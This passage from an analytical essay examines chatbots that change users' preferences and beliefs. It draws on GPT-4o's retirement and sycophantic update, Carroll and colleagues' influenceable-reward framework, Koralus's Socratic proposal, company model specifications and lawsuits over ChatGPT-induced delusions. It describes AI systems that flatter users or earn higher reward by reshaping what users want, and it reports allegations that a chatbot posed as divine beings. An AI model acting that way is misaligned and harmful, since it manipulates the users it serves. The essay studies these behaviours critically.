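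Some GPT-4o users said they would lose a great deal. TechCrunch reported that one user, in an open letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as part of their peace and emotional balance. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to build their own copies. They could do this partly because OpenAI had left the model available to software developers.

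These users may have been right that GPT-4o had improved their lives. OpenAI couldn't tell from their protests, because a model that flatters people will probably leave many of them fond of it whether or not it helped them. But dismissing them all as dependent would be just as careless. Some will have slept better, drunk less or found the courage to see a doctor, and a relative could confirm these changes.

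The retirement was also a chance to study what happens when people stop using a chatbot. People usually stop for their own reasons, such as feeling better or getting bored, which makes it hard to tell what stopping did to them. In February everybody lost GPT-4o on the same day. Researchers could have questioned its heavy users and their relatives in January and again in May, along with people who had been using a model that remained available. Lasting distress would have suggested dependence. If GPT-4o's users had kept their better habits, as the Mexican women did after they stopped using Mindsurf, that would have supported the users' claim that the conversations did them good.

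### Paternalism or a product decision

The February retirement doesn't fit the definition of paternalism well. A bakery that drops a loaf because few people buy it isn't interfering with the last customer who liked it, and OpenAI gave much the same reason for retiring GPT-4o. But the company already faced lawsuits over the model, and it may also have wanted to protect users from harm or itself from legal liability. As with relatives, mixed motives make the definition hard to apply.

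The April withdrawal looks more paternalistic because OpenAI thought the replies were bad for users, including those who enjoyed them, but it was at most soft paternalism, like seizing the man who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. Users hadn't chosen the flattery. The update changed a program they were already using, and few could have known how little its praise was worth. If OpenAI had instead offered a setting labelled "flatters you" and some users had knowingly switched it on, removing it purely for their own good would have been hard paternalism.

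OpenAI could still have treated people badly without being paternalistic. A therapist who retires isn't overriding her patients' choices, but she would normally give them notice and help them find someone else. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users 15 days' notice in February. Pettigrew's worry about actors with great power over people's lives applies here, because someone who talks to a model every night depends on a company that can suddenly change the model's personality.

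In August OpenAI gave its customers what they asked for, after they had been talking to GPT-4o for up to 15 months. Those conversations may have shaped what they wanted from a chatbot. If so, OpenAI was satisfying preferences that its own product had helped create, and its decision was less clearly the opposite of paternalism than it sounds.

### Serving the initial, current or final preferences

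*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. Developers commonly train an AI system by scoring each result with a number, called a reward, and adjusting the system to make the reward as high as possible. The usual mathematics treats what a person wants as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let the person's state of mind change, partly because of what the system does, and give each state of mind its own way of scoring results. The same result can then score well under one state of mind and badly under another, so the developer has to specify which state of mind's scores to use.

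Suppose a chatbot can deal with Ruth's questions about guilt in three ways over two months. It can avoid religion, which leaves her values unchanged. It can discuss religion and raise objections to whatever she suggests. Or it can agree with every doubt she has. The last two change her values at the end of the first month, in different ways. In the table, she scores each month out of 10, first by the values she started with and then by those she ends up with.

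| What the chatbot does | Scores by her first values | Scores by her last values | Initial total | Current total | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids religion | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| Raises objections | 4, 4 | 6, 10 | 8 | **14** | 16 |
| Agrees with every doubt | 1, 1 | 10, 10 | 2 | 11 | **20** |

A system built to serve Ruth's initial preferences judges both months by her first values, so it avoids religion. One built to serve her final preferences judges both months by her last values, even though she didn't hold them in the first month, and so it agrees with every doubt. One built to serve her current preferences judges each month by the values she has at the time. Raising objections then scores 4 for the first month and 10 for the second, and the total of 14 is the highest of any option. Pettigrew's weights for different selves wouldn't solve the problem, because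 the system could still raise its total by making Ruth easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues found problems with all three. Serving a person's initial preferences can lock the person into them. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, a therapy chatbot that serves those preferences will keep encouraging them, even if he would soon have begun to question them himself. It can also change people for the worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing even after he comes to hate it.

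Serving current preferences seems more respectful, since each moment belongs to the person living through it, but it lets a system gain by changing what the person wants. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first one the system shows him scores −100, and each later one scores +100 because Bob now likes them. Leaving him alone scores 0, so showing him conspiracy theories breaks even at the second step and is ahead from the third. The system would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even though he objected beforehand.

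Judging by final preferences is appealing because people often understand their lives better later on. But it gives the system the most freedom to change people, because the earlier self's objections don't count. Even with only one step, the system does best by changing Bob, who will approve of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training resembles this, because people rate replies after reading them. A model can then earn a higher rating by persuading or flattering the rater.

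In April 2025 OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. Carroll and colleagues explain why this helps only in some cases. Clickbait gets a quick click but makes people distrust whatever recommended it, so a system that optimizes for the longer term will avoid it. Ayrin lost interest in Leo when it started agreeing with everything, and a measure of her satisfaction over several months would have shown that. But optimizing for the longer term also makes it worthwhile to change Bob. If flattery leaves Ruth permanently content, her long-term satisfaction will be high, and the flattery will count as a success.

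Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the values a person would have had without the system, but nobody knows what Ruth would believe now if she had never asked a chatbot about guilt. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every self the person could become. In the table, only avoiding religion passes this test. Helping Ruth drink less would probably pass too, if none of her possible selves would mind. They conclude that every objective either encourages influence people may not want or restricts the system so much that it is often useless.

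The examples are simple and assume that the system knows everybody's preferences. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot, since refusing to discuss God might influence Ruth too. Still, Carroll and colleagues seem right that you can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is acceptable. A teacher who makes a bored pupil fall in love with algebra could produce the same scores as the system that changed Bob. People usually approve of the teacher, so they must be judging something besides the scores.

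### Judging how the conversation went

People may judge a change in someone's worldview by how it came about. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, takes this approach in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He thinks people will need AI to cope with complicated decisions, but worries about systems that frame choices to steer people towards what someone else considers good for them. Nudges that seem harmless in a cafeteria could erode people's autonomy if an AI applied them to most of their decisions. He wants AI to work more like Socrates, asking questions and testing answers, so that people keep control of their judgments.

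On this view, a developer has to ask whether the inquiry remained Ruth's own, and doesn't have to choose between the earlier and later Ruth. Someone could read her log to see who chose the next question, whether the replies raised points against the view she was leaning towards, and whether she could have reached a different conclusion without the chatbot trying to pull her back. In the table, Koralus would presumably favour raising objections, whatever the scores were.

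That makes his approach attractive to a company, which can control how its model replies but not how Ruth's life turns out. Unlike all the approaches based on final preferences, it also doesn't rely on her gladness. But questions can steer people too. A chatbot that asks "Who taught you to feel guilty?" directs Ruth's attention to her church, while "Whom did you hurt?" directs it to her sister. Neither question is dishonest, and there may be no neutral question to start with. A developer could at least check whether its model asks everyone who taught them to feel guilty, or only people who already seem to be leaving a church.

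Ruth may not have wanted an inquiry, either. Someone who types at eleven at night that she feels guilty may want comfort, and a string of Socratic questions could be unkind. Even a well-conducted inquiry can have a bad outcome, because Ruth might reason carefully, leave the church and be lonely for the rest of her life. Koralus's standard would help show whether the developer had treated her properly, but whether the change was good for her, or for Anne, would still depend on what happened afterwards.

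### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

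*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to Ruth's case, which concerns what people would want on reflection. OpenAI doesn't want a model that simply follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval. It also doesn't want one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to new information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. It can raise these things, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

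Under this rule, a chatbot could ask Ruth in month three whether she had talked to Anne about any of this, and point out that leaving the church might mean losing their Sundays together. It couldn't push her back to church, or out of it, on the theory that she would be grateful later. The rule therefore forbids steering her towards a final self the model has predicted. It leaves the decision to Ruth as she is now, after some help with thinking, but the chatbot can influence her again through that help.

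OpenAI's example of a user who might regret sending an angry email is an easy case, since most people would regret it by the next morning. Ruth could reflect for years without her two selves ever agreeing. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases, and he seems to be right about worldview change.

The new rules on memory may matter more for Ruth than those on reflection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that a model shouldn't store a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. If Ruth writes one bad evening that she no longer believes any of it, and the program saves this as a fact about her and answers every later question accordingly, it could turn a passing mood into a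 lasting belief. Carroll and colleagues' worry about locking people into their initial preferences would then apply to how Ruth felt that evening.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or try to make them rely on it. The company accepts some reliance, but thinks it matters whether users "would endorse this reliance on reflection". If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while helping them find other sources of support.

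Mowshowitz sees the two documents as different in kind, with OpenAI's consisting of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's emphasising character and virtue. For Ruth the difference may be smaller, because both companies tell their models to respect her choices and to look beyond what she wants this minute, and both rely on what she would think on reflection. Neither approach settles which version of Ruth's judgment should count. In month eight she would probably endorse having talked to a chatbot every night, but she might have been appalled by the idea when she still went to church.

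Anthropic's rule about other sources of support is more useful because it doesn't depend on Ruth's values. Whatever she believes about consciousness, she will need people who can notice if she is ill or bring her a meal. A chatbot can encourage her to see Anne without taking Anne's side about God.

These documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it consulted more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It also introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. However, OpenAI set those standards itself, and the clinicians who applied them often disagreed.

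### Letting users choose who hears

Since May 2026, OpenAI has also let adults name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may alert in serious self-harm situations, an optional feature described in its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Users must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea, and can name one adult, who has a week to accept, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026). An automated system flags the conversation, and trained reviewers look at it before anyone contacts the person named. In the alert, OpenAI asks that person to check on the user but leaves out what the user wrote, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact for ChatGPT to alert a designated person*.

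Kay Tanner had to decide for herself when to worry and whom to tell. Under this arrangement, the user decides in advance who should be told, so much of the objection to interfering relatives doesn't apply. The choice resembles an instruction from an earlier self, but it is much milder than the one Parfit's Russian gives, because it leads to a phone call and leaves every decision with the user.

It wouldn't have helped Anne, because Ruth was in no danger of harming herself and the feature doesn't cover new beliefs about consciousness. That limit is sensible. If OpenAI told relatives whenever someone's religion seemed to be changing, it would expose people to the families they had most reason to hide the change from, and a company would be using software to decide which beliefs were worrying.

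A version that users could adjust would avoid this. In September, Ruth might ask the app to suggest that she call Anne, or to tell Anne directly, if she ever spent more than three hours a night talking to it. The app could measure hours without judging her theology. But Ruth would have to be free to change the instruction, and by month eight she might well have removed her sister from it. The app could then remind her why she had chosen Anne and do nothing more.

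### The lawsuits

Allan Brooks's lawsuit is one of seven brought against OpenAI in California in November 2025 with help from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project. Four came from the families of people who had died by suicide, and three from people who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions. Hannah Madden's case is the closest to a worldview change. She says she had been asking ChatGPT about spirituality, and that it spoke as divine beings and encouraged her to leave her job. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon, despite warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. No court seems to have decided yet whether ChatGPT harmed Brooks or Madden.

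OpenAI's admission about the April update may help them less than it seems to. Brooks asked about pi in May, after the company had withdrawn the update, so he would have to show that the ordinary version of GPT-4o was also defective and that this defect, more than anything else in his life, caused what followed. The chat log can show what ChatGPT replied, but a court will depend largely on Brooks, people who knew him and expert witnesses to determine what those three weeks did to his health, work and sons.

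In the three cases about delusions, the account of the harm comes from the person after they have rejected the beliefs, as it did when David Molko sued the Unification Church. In the other four, it comes from the family, because the person can no longer give one. Both kinds of witness deserve a hearing, but the courts won't hear from people who still believe that ChatGPT revealed the truth to them, or from people whose lives improved because of it.

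Developers will pay attention to the results, because damages are expensive. The safest response might be for a chatbot to avoid religion altogether, as in the first row of the table. That would protect some people and disappoint others, who would never appear in court. The user who wrote to Altman could complain about losing GPT-4o, but would struggle to find a law that its retirement had broken. Anne is no better placed to sue over her loss, because it was her sister who stopped coming to lunch.
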